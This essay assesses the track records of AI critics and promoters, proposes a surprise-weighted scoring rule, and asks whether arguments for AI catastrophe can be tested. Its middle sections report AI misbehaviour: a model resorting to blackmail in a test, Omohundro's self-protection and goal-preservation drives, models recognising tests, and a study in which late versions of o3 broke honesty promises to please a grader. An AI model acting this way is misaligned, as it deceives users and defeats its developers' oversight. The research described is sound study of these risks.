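In April 2026, Marcus claimed "massive vindication" in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He was writing about Claude Code, an Anthropic product in which an LLM writes and runs software. A leak of its source code had revealed a 3,167-line component, much of it if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus argued that Claude Code succeeded because it is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with symbolic tools, and not because of scaling.

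Marcus had predicted something like this. In June 2022 he wrote that he would count it as a paradigm shift if the field stopped simply scaling up LLMs and made them one component of a larger system, with additions such as a symbolic memory. Marcus (2024) put the forecast in its title, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. Coding agents do now run programs, read the error messages and search through files. Some leading researchers had seemed to expect otherwise. Marcus's post *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2020, "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything."

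The word "neurosymbolic" excludes very little. Belle and Marcus mention the approach's "broad church" nature in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. A reader commenting on the April post pointed out that OpenAI had screened GPT-3's output with simple string matching. By a loose enough standard, that made GPT-3 neurosymbolic too, although Marcus had used it as his main example of what scaling alone could not do. Hinton's supporters can just as easily call Claude Code a triumph of deep learning, because a neural network decides what to do next. Marcus anticipated this in 2022, when he wrote that if AGI turned out to be half LLM and half symbolic program, both camps could claim victory.

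Marcus's claim about the cause of Claude Code's success is easier to test. If the symbolic parts matter most, replacing its model with an LLM from 2022 should hurt performance less than removing its tools. ARC-AGI-3 offers indirect evidence. Claude models went from almost nothing to a high score in its standard harness between March and December 2026. The software around them was of the same kind throughout, so the improvement must have come mainly from the models. Marcus could reply that developers use symbolic programs to check a model's answers during training. They do, but that is a different explanation from the if-then rules in the leaked code.

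The forecast that LLMs would work together with symbolic tools was a real one, and it came true. The claim that these tools are the main reason for recent progress is an interpretation, and the evidence so far is against it. Marcus also says that the first part of a programme he set out in 2020 has come to pass. His prediction that the rest, which concerns knowledge, reasoning and world models, will follow "in time" is an "eventually" claim.

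The 2024 post also made a clearly wrong prediction, that generative AI would "soon flame out", though not disappear completely. Less than two years later, Marcus called a generative AI product the biggest advance since the LLM.

His best-known phrase is harder to score. Marcus (2026) complained in May that people misremember his 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", which he says argued only that scaling pure LLMs would not lead to AGI. His posts from June 2022 support this reading. But anyone who went by the title would have expected much less from deep learning than it has since delivered.

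### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, called it arguably the most dramatic day in the history of mathematics. The next day, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the new system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that would work nowhere else. OpenAI had published too little to tell. He wanted to know how often the system failed, how OpenAI had trained it, and whether it wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. These are good questions because the answers would help predict what else the method can do. Marcus didn't say which answers would convince him that the system was a step toward AGI.

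After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed how much it owed to Lean and to a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He added that he had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. This is the best revision in his record. His older diagnosis led him to expect absurd mistakes everywhere, while the revised one lets him predict where progress will be fast and where it will be slow. Mathematics has since advanced very fast, which makes the revision progressive in Lakatos's sense.

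But it does not separate him from all his opponents. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested. Any disagreement between the two men would have to be about subjects such as engineering design, where a computer can check only part of the work, so results there would be more informative than another theorem.

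Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. He wrote that the proof reminded him of the 1997 chess match, a feat of special-purpose brute force that led to little else. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also runs the coding agent he had praised in April. He doesn't explain in either of his autumn posts what the results mean for his earlier view that LLMs have no model of the world.

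### Counting 2,218 claims

In March 2026 a GitHub user published a dataset of every testable claim in Marcus's newsletter. According to *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), the dataset contains 2,218 claims from 474 posts since May 2022, scored against the evidence as of 2 March. The specific technical claims did best. In a discussion reproduced on the news reader frontpage, the dataset's creator said the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to make things up, and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. The sweeping claims that deep learning was hitting a wall did worst, and Marcus made them more often as more evidence contradicted them.

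These figures are rough because Claude and ChatGPT did the scoring, no human checked the verdicts, and the dataset doesn't include the evidence behind each one. Its creator acknowledged that LLMs were judging claims about LLMs, and called the result "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict". The dataset also leaves out the earlier GPT-2 and GPT-3 lists.

The main problem is that the dataset counts every claim equally, which better scoring would not solve. One commenter found that the supported claims included the observation that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. In a simple count, that offsets a failed forecast about the whole industry. Repetition also distorts the count, because 63 claims about a bubble may amount to one forecast made 63 times. If the bubble bursts next year, dozens of verdicts will change at once. Another commenter suggested linking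 claims into chains of argument, so that a true claim would count for less when the critic had used it to support a false one.

### Ed Zitron: wrong outcomes and wrong reasons

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, attacks AI mainly as a business. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 audit by the programmer Dan Luu, checks both Zitron's forecasts and the reasoning behind them. Luu points out that sensible reasoning can still lead to a wrong forecast through bad luck, and that a forecaster with bad reasons may be right every time by luck or by an intuition they can't put into words. He found that Zitron's forecasts and reasoning were both usually wrong.

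In November 2024, Zitron said that Meta was dying and that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. Zitron had based his argument about Meta on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, but Meta's own figures showed growing use of its products. That weakens his argument, even though a defender could say that Meta hasn't died yet. He also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. Calling the target unrealistic also conflicts with his claim that Google was forcing AI into its products, because a company desperate enough to do that could easily have hit the target.

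Zitron's main technical argument was that models would keep hallucinating as much as they did in 2024, so their performance could not improve. Luu noted that year that a program could already get better code out of an LLM by running it in a loop until the tests passed. There was therefore reason to doubt that hallucination would prevent improvement even before Zitron's forecast failed.

Luu did not score Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but nearly every company that spends more than it earns does one or the other, so Luu gave no credit. ChatGPT drew up the audit's list of predictions, and Luu, who then read or skimmed the posts, expected to have made some mistakes. But the figures for revenue and users are easy to check.

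Zitron may yet be right about the finances of some AI company. As Luu argues, this would change who gets rich more than what the technology can do. Better models don't guarantee a profit, either. Critics and promoters who slide between finances and capabilities should get a separate score for each.

### Promoters' missed deadlines

Promoters of AI have missed plenty of deadlines of their own. Taylor's review includes these:

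| Forecaster | Forecast | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | False |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
| A commentator called kimmonismus, 2025 | With six more months of work, the AI agent Manus will replace half of all white-collar jobs | False |

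Taylor found that most forecasts for 2025 had overestimated AI, but pointed out that people who expect little from the next year seldom make notable predictions about it. Scoring can also depend heavily on a forecast's wording. Amodei had not said what his 90% referred to, so a scorer who counted lines of code, which Taylor refused to do, might have reached a different verdict.

Musk responded to failure by moving the date. In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". Each new date is a new forecast, and it should count as another miss if the date passes without the predicted result. Marcus had once offered Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no AGI by 2029, and got no reply. David Patterson saw "zero chance" that AI would be unable to do all jobs by the end of 2026, and in early December 2026 it still couldn't.

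McLau's prediction was a near miss. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved less than eleven months after the deadline, though by a rival company's model and a human mathematician. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 a week before it appeared. Other promoters did better. Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and by that autumn GPT-6 Astra could work for longer, though not reliably.

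### A rule for scoring

A scorer should first settle a prediction's wording. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year with a deadline, leaves the text unchanged and grades them in public a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. It treats a prediction that comes true late as a miss, which is right, because otherwise the deadline would mean nothing. The report grades its own predictions, but it justifies every verdict so that others can dispute it. Outsiders should check those verdicts, because graders can disagree widely. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, while Luu went through the same predictions and arrived at 7%.

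The second step is to weight each claim by how surprising it was. Let p be the probability that well-informed people gave the claim beforehand, and q the probability that its author gave it. The score is then:

- log₂(q / p) if the claim comes true
- log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't

A claim that everyone already accepts adds almost nothing to a critic's score, because q and p are nearly equal. Suppose a critic makes 90 safe claims (p = 0.95, q = 0.99), which all come true, and ten bold ones (p = 0.1, q = 0.9), which all fail. A simple count gives 90% accuracy, but the weighted score is 90 × 0.06 − 10 × 3.17, or about −26.

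The formula can also compare two rivals. If AGI arrives after a paradigm shift, Marcus, who gave that 90%, will outscore Alexander, who gave it 60%, by 0.58 points. If it arrives without one, Marcus will trail by 2 points. Most people give no probabilities, so the scorer has to infer q from phrases like "for sure", preferably before the outcome is known and in the same way for both sides.

A claim that a critic drops without comment should count as a miss. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes people who say nobody ever denied that AI could do the latest impressive thing, when they had denied it themselves. A critic who openly withdraws a claim has still missed, but has given readers a reason to trust the next one. Marcus openly withdrew some of his GPT-3 examples when he told Alexander that they no longer held.

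Claims without a date need a default deadline, or critics could avoid being scored wrong by leaving dates out. Zitron, for instance, wrote after some failed forecasts that attaching dates wasn't very useful, and made fewer dated forecasts from then on. A scorer might announce that "soon" means two years unless the critic objects. Under that rule, Marcus's forecast that generative AI would soon flame out would have expired in July 2026.

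## Is the case for AI danger itself unfalsifiable?

The alignment field, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, also began as an outsider critique. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and works outside universities and AI companies, has warned since the 2000s that researchers were on course to build something they could not control. The leading companies now have alignment teams, but Yudkowsky still rejects their whole approach. His main claim is that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build an AI far more intelligent than people, it will kill everyone. His critics say that nothing could count against this claim before such an AI is built.

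### The charge

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors reproduce, and it would have been hard to predict from this that people would enjoy ice cream. Training favours whatever earns a good score, so they think it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will want once it has the power to get it. They expect such an AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

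Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers no theory that data could contradict. They founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, so they have a financial interest in the answer, but readers can check their complaints. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligent AI and none about earlier systems. They also object that the book relies on parables. The chapter on why AIs would have the wrong goals spends some 800 words on a conversation between aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no experiments.

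Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reading all evidence one way. The book's online appendix lists six cases of bad behaviour, including an LLM that resorted to blackmail and another that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour, but Barnett and colleagues consider all six cases recognisably human. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers trained LLMs to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone.

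Barnett made an earlier version of the charge in a 2024 online comment on MIRI's plans. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% unless governments paused AI development. He argued that anyone whose model of the world supports such confidence should be able to derive new predictions from it about the years before the disaster. He knew of no major prediction of this kind from MIRI that had come true in 20 years.

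Other critics pointed to Yudkowsky's failed expectations. He had thought a small group might write a self-improving program, and had expected little from neural networks. These failures don't fit the charge of unfalsifiability, because a view can only turn out wrong if it ruled something out. The fairer complaint is that the failures did not make him much less confident. Lakatos would have asked what new predictions the revised view had made since.

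The complaint about parables is weaker, because the book's argument can be made without them. A commenter signing as S.K. restated it this way: people dominate other species through intelligence, nobody can read a model's reasons from its inner workings, training produces goals that only correlate with what the developers wanted, and an AI with such goals would win a conflict with people. Each of these claims is open to argument. S.K. also gave an example of a drive that isn't obviously human, the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models developed. But neither side had said beforehand what would count as alien, so none of these cases can settle the question.

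### Replies about prediction

One defender of the warnings compared them to telling someone in a burning room that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the person will die. Checking the first two predictions tests the warning against the view that the fire will go out, but not against the view that it will grow and somehow spare the person. Similarly, people who warned about AI predicted, against widespread doubt, that general-purpose AI would arrive within a lifetime and would act as an agent, not just a tool. LLMs that work alone for hours are evidence for them and against the doubters, but not against an optimist who expected the same machines and a good outcome. If the optimist and the pessimist make the same predictions up to the final outcome, the optimist's view is as untestable before then as the pessimist's.

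That is correct, but it doesn't justify confidence on either side. Evidence that is equally likely under both views cannot have raised anyone's confidence from 50% to 95%, so the extra confidence has to come from the theoretical arguments. The two views also disagree about some of what happens before the end. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to stop working.

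Yudkowsky has also answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, the chess program, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, nobody knows when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, less than one in a quintillion. Barnett replied that he had seen no comparable argument for what happens after AI surpasses people, or even a clear account of what it would mean for the AI to "win". Another participant added that people who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something in between. A climate model for 2100 also gives figures for 2040, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say where to look for it next month. These objections are sound. People have repeatedly tested the theory behind each of the examples, but no one has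 done the same for a theory of superintelligence, so the comparisons support the warning less than they seem to.

### Warnings that come true too late

Some true warnings can be confirmed only by the disaster they predict. Suppose a bridge is rated for 40 tonnes but has never carried more than 20, and an engineer warns that it would collapse at 40. Driving a 40-tonne lorry across to find out would be too dangerous, but engineers can check other consequences of the warning today. They can pull samples of the steel until they break, load a copy of a girder to destruction in a laboratory, and measure how far the bridge sags under lighter loads. If they calculate that the bridge should sag 5 millimetres under 10 tonnes and 10 millimetres under 20, but measure 6 and 17, something is wrong with the bridge or the calculations.

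Light loads don't reveal every danger. A slender column can stay almost straight until it reaches a critical load and then buckle. Engineers predict this with a formula that others have tested on expendable columns. People can also explain away a warning sign. In August 1907, inspectors at the unfinished Quebec Bridge measured growing bends in the steel, but the builders insisted the pieces had arrived bent. The bridge collapsed that month and killed 75 workers.

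Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence resembles the column. They argue that developers can test and correct an AI before it can overpower people, but that afterwards their methods have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt the line is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage in which people can still correct mistakes. A commenter on a copy of their essay objected that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so the case for it has to rest on logic.

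That is possible, but no one has a formula for AI like the one for columns, which was tested on small columns and is known to apply to large ones. AI is also harder to test than steel, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. S.K. adds that no current model could survive on its own, so even one with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking people now.

Developers train models to be friendly, which partly justifies treating good and bad behaviour differently. Suppose that after this training, a safe model is friendly in 99% of conversations and a dangerous one in 98%. One hostile conversation then doubles the odds that the model is dangerous (0.02/0.01), while one friendly conversation lowers them by only about 1% (0.98/0.99). A colleague who brings cookies gives better evidence of kindness, because nobody trained the colleague to bring them. But if hostility is evidence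 of danger, friendliness must be at least slight evidence against it, so Yudkowsky and Soares can call it weak evidence but can't dismiss it entirely.

### Omohundro's drives

The case for danger is easier to test in parts. One part comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argued in 2008 that AIs with almost any goal would develop certain "drives". Even a machine built only to play chess would have reason to improve itself, protect itself, stop people from changing its goal and acquire more resources, because each of these would help it win.

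Armstrong and colleagues separated the claim that an AI could develop these drives from the claim that it very likely would. They found strong support for the first claim, since each step makes the machine better at its task. The second claim needs further assumptions. People can pursue all sorts of goals, yet many turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational, so anyone who expects almost all AIs to be different has to explain why.

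Omohundro's argument also assumes that an AI will turn itself into an expected utility maximiser, an agent that gives every outcome a numerical value and always picks the action with the highest average value. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that other agents can in principle be exploited, for example by a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. Armstrong and colleagues replied that people can be exploited this way too but seldom lose much. An AI might also judge the change too risky, because it could permanently lose something it values but failed to include in its formula for valuing outcomes. The pressure to change would be greatest among fierce competitors.

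They also noted that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be complicated enough. "Advanced AIs will maximise utility" therefore rules out nothing until someone specifies the kind of function. They concluded that Omohundro's work is better treated as a warning of what could happen than as a law. Like supply and demand curves, they wrote, it is a simplified model that is useful partly because designers can explain how their own system departs from it.

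One clear example is enough to establish the "could" claim. The blackmail case on Yudkowsky and Soares's list is relevant to that claim whether the motive was human or alien, though the behaviour occurred only in a test. The "very likely" claim is about frequency, so to test it researchers would have to count how often capable agents pass up safe opportunities to gain resources or avoid a shutdown.

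### Reward-seeking in o3

The claim that training produces goals other than the intended ones now has a more direct test. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will score highly and does that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A model that refrains from cheating only because a grader would probably detect it is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behaviour looks perfect, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish it from a model whose goal is to do the job properly.

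Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fictitious memos, articles and style guides and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

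gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where R is how often the model used style f. A positive gap means that it sided with the grader. The two preferences have to conflict, because in early trials with only one of them, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

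They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish it only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader's wishes conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
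|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader also tended to grow during training, while their choices between other authorities changed little. If more training had made o3 care about what its developers wanted, the gap would have shrunk instead.

The study examined unreleased versions of o3 on coding tasks, so it doesn't show how the released model behaved. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a short course, but vigji published the code and all the results, so others can investigate why the result differed.

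The o3 result partly supports both sides. It counts against the simple view of Barnett and colleagues that "you do get what you train for", if "what you train for" means what the developers wanted. They could reply that training rewarded high scores and produced a model that seeks them. The result fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce something other than what was intended, but not their claim that the resulting preferences are practically impossible to predict. Ajeya Cotra, another alignment researcher, described this failure in 2022, so the alignment field did predict it successfully, though Yudkowsky and Soares did not.

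### More varied training

The next prediction concerns what makes reward-seeking spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely it goes with success. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the share of such attempts rises to

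(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 11.8%

although nobody rewarded thinking about the grader as such. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the equation closely tracked the spread of such traits in controlled training runs, and that a trait absent at the start could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, a model that divides a million practice attempts among ten kinds of task gets 100,000 at each, enough to learn a separate trick for every one. If it divides them among 10,000 kinds, it gets only 100 at each, but working out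 what the grader rewards may help with all of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking could be very rare at first and still take over if the training was varied enough.

This prediction is useful because many people would expect the opposite, that varied practice teaches a model what its developers mean. Researchers could train two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on a few kinds of task and one on many, and compare their gaps. But following instructions carefully also works across environments, so variety might favour that instead. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training models on traits such as truthfulness improved their behaviour on other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. Evidence about which traits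 spread is still patchy on both sides.

### When the claim of safety lacks evidence

Claims that AI is safe need testing too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. It argued in part that a model was very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected its behaviour generally and that the company had not noticed. But the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

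METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

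Passing an audit is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the audit is better at detecting misalignment. Suppose 10% of models are misaligned and every safe model passes. If the audit catches 95% of misaligned models, a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being misaligned. If it catches only 30%, the chance is about 7%. A company that doesn't know its audit's detection rate can't tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

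In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk from AI speeding up research was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Thresholds like this are a good way to make a safety claim testable, if the company can tell when a model has crossed one.

### What each side could commit to

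The overall probability that AI will destroy humanity, or P(doom), is the hardest part of the case to test. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that published estimates run from 0 to 99% or more, and asks what outcome would show that an estimate of 30% was wrong. Survival wouldn't show this, and nobody could check after extinction. The essay recommends testing narrower claims, such as those about when models deceive people and how often alignment methods fail. This is good advice, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on addressing the overall risk, and any decision implies a rough judgement of its size.

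| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning makes models put the grader before their developers | The gap stays flat or shrinks over training in most leading models |
| More varied training favours reward-seeking | With equal computing power, the model with more varied training has no larger gap |
| Capable AIs will very likely seek power and protect themselves | Agents that believe nobody is watching rarely take such opportunities |
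| Developers can keep AI safe by fixing problems as they appear | A serious fault survives several rounds of fixes, or first appears in a system too powerful to correct |
| Superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone | Nothing direct yet, only failures of the claims it depends on |

Yudkowsky and Soares could say which of the first three results would lower their confidence, and by how much. They could also name the level of ability at which good behaviour would start to count as real evidence. If they set that level at the point where an AI could defeat humanity, they should acknowledge that no safe test could reassure them.

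Barnett and colleagues also make an "eventually" claim, because developers can always promise to fix the next version. They could name a fault, such as breaking promises to get a higher score from a grader, and a date by which developers will have removed it even when models believe nobody is checking. If the fault is still there on that date, they would concede that fixing problems as they appear is not enough. Anthropic and its competitors could let outsiders plant hidden faults in test models, then publish how many the companies' own auditors find. They could also commit in advance not to cite a clean audit as evidence of safety if the detection rate falls below a set minimum.

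## Which signs of quality could have been read in advance

Commitments like these take months or years to settle anything. A researcher who receives an unfamiliar critique has to decide within minutes whether to keep reading, and can judge it only by who wrote it and what it says. Past cases give some idea of how much either would have helped, provided we count only signs that were visible before the outcome was known.

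### Who wrote it

Some of the best evidence that outsiders can succeed where specialists fail comes from InnoCentive, a company that posted firms' research problems on the web for anyone to solve. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 of these problems, most of which the firms' own scientists had failed to solve. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions, 59 won prizes, together solving 49 problems. In a survey, 320 of the entrants rated how far the problem was from their own field on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, though this was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

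Of the outsiders surveyed, 65% had doctorates, and the winners had spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the rest. Entrants who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better, so the typical winner was closer to a specialist from another field than to a generalist. The choice of problems also favoured outsiders, because a firm had no reason to post a problem its own chemists could solve. The study therefore shows that outsiders are useful for problems that specialists leave unsolved, but not that they are better in general.

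Jeppesen and Lakhani also found that women were more likely to win than men. They suggest that women approach problems with fewer of the scientific establishment's assumptions because it has often excluded them. In the survey, 7 of 32 women had won, compared with 32 of 288 men. Among all 993 entrants the difference was much smaller, 8% of women against 6% of men, so this is weak evidence that a lack of standing helps.

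In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied small fields of biomedical research after the early deaths of 452 star scientists. Compared with similar fields whose stars had lived, these fields had about 21% fewer papers by the stars' former collaborators and 8.6% more by everyone else. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations. Most of the scientists behind the increase were new to the field, though not necessarily to science.

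In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three had edited journals, so hardly any had been in a position to keep outsiders out. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. A field may therefore lack good outside work because few outsiders attempt any. But the newcomers used ideas from elsewhere to work on the field's usual questions, and did not radically disrupt it. Their success is a reason to welcome scientists from neighbouring fields, but it is little evidence for or against a critic who thinks the whole field is misguided.

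A third finding, which people often cite against experts, was a mistake. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions of when AI would arrive, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014. But AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. In that column, "expert authority" seems to have meant that the forecaster relied on expert intuition, their own or someone else's, without giving further reasons. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made an error, so their comparison isn't evidence that expertise doesn't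 help.

When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's background, the groups' timelines differed. Among researchers working on human-level AI, 54% of predictions lay 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% more than 75 years ahead. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, the figures were 13% and 50%. The cleaned version of the data described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is small, with only 65 entries, and it doesn't show which group was right. People who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

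A forecasting tournament in 2022 provides a better test. The organisers asked for probabilities from 169 people, some of them experts on the subjects and others superforecasters, who have outstanding records at forecasting in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 questions settled by 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. On four questions about AI progress, however, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6%.

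Knowing the field seems to have helped, but on all four questions progress was faster than most people expected, so anyone more optimistic would have scored better, whatever they knew. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no consistent link between accuracy on the settled questions and people's estimates of long-term risk. A good record on short-term questions is therefore little help in choosing between an optimist and a pessimist about the coming decades.

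A forecaster's track record also depends on who scores it. Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and the volunteers rated them true or weakly true 42% of the time, compared with 86% in Kurzweil's own review and 7% in Luu's.

### A posed problem and a verdict on a field

InnoCentive's clients stated in advance what a solution had to do, and judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. They could also tolerate many failures. If ten people each have a 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The client tests all ten entries and pays only for the one that works.

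Suppose that ten critics give ten unrelated reasons why LLMs are a dead end, and that each has a 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is again about 40%. But nobody can test the ten reasons in an afternoon, and a reader who believes any one of them has a 95% chance of being wrong. Outsiders as a group can be valuable to a field even if nearly all of them are wrong, but only if the field can find the few who are right.

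Jeppesen and Lakhani's historical example shows the same difference. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding a ship's longitude. Isaac Newton, who was advising the judges, thought only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with an accurate clock. The law had fixed how many degrees of error were acceptable, so a voyage could show whether the clock was good enough without anyone having to decide whether astronomy was on the wrong track.

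Judging a whole field is hard for insiders too. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of the conditions under which experts judge well. These include repetitive tasks that can be broken into parts, and feedback on mistakes. Someone who predicts the fate of a research programme does so only once and may wait twenty years for feedback. Armstrong and colleagues still don't treat outsiders as equal to experts, because an expert's experience can make up for a gap in an argument, while a non-expert's argument has to hold up without that support.

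They therefore recommend reading non-experts' predictions without knowing who wrote them. If that is impossible, the reader can imagine that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the argument seems better or worse depending on the name, the reader is judging the person rather than the argument.

### Three questions for the text

The disputes over neural networks, expert systems and LLMs suggest three questions to ask of any critique:

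1. What observation would the author accept as a refutation?
2. What cause of the failure does the author name, and what would remove it?
3. What does the author predict that insiders do not expect?

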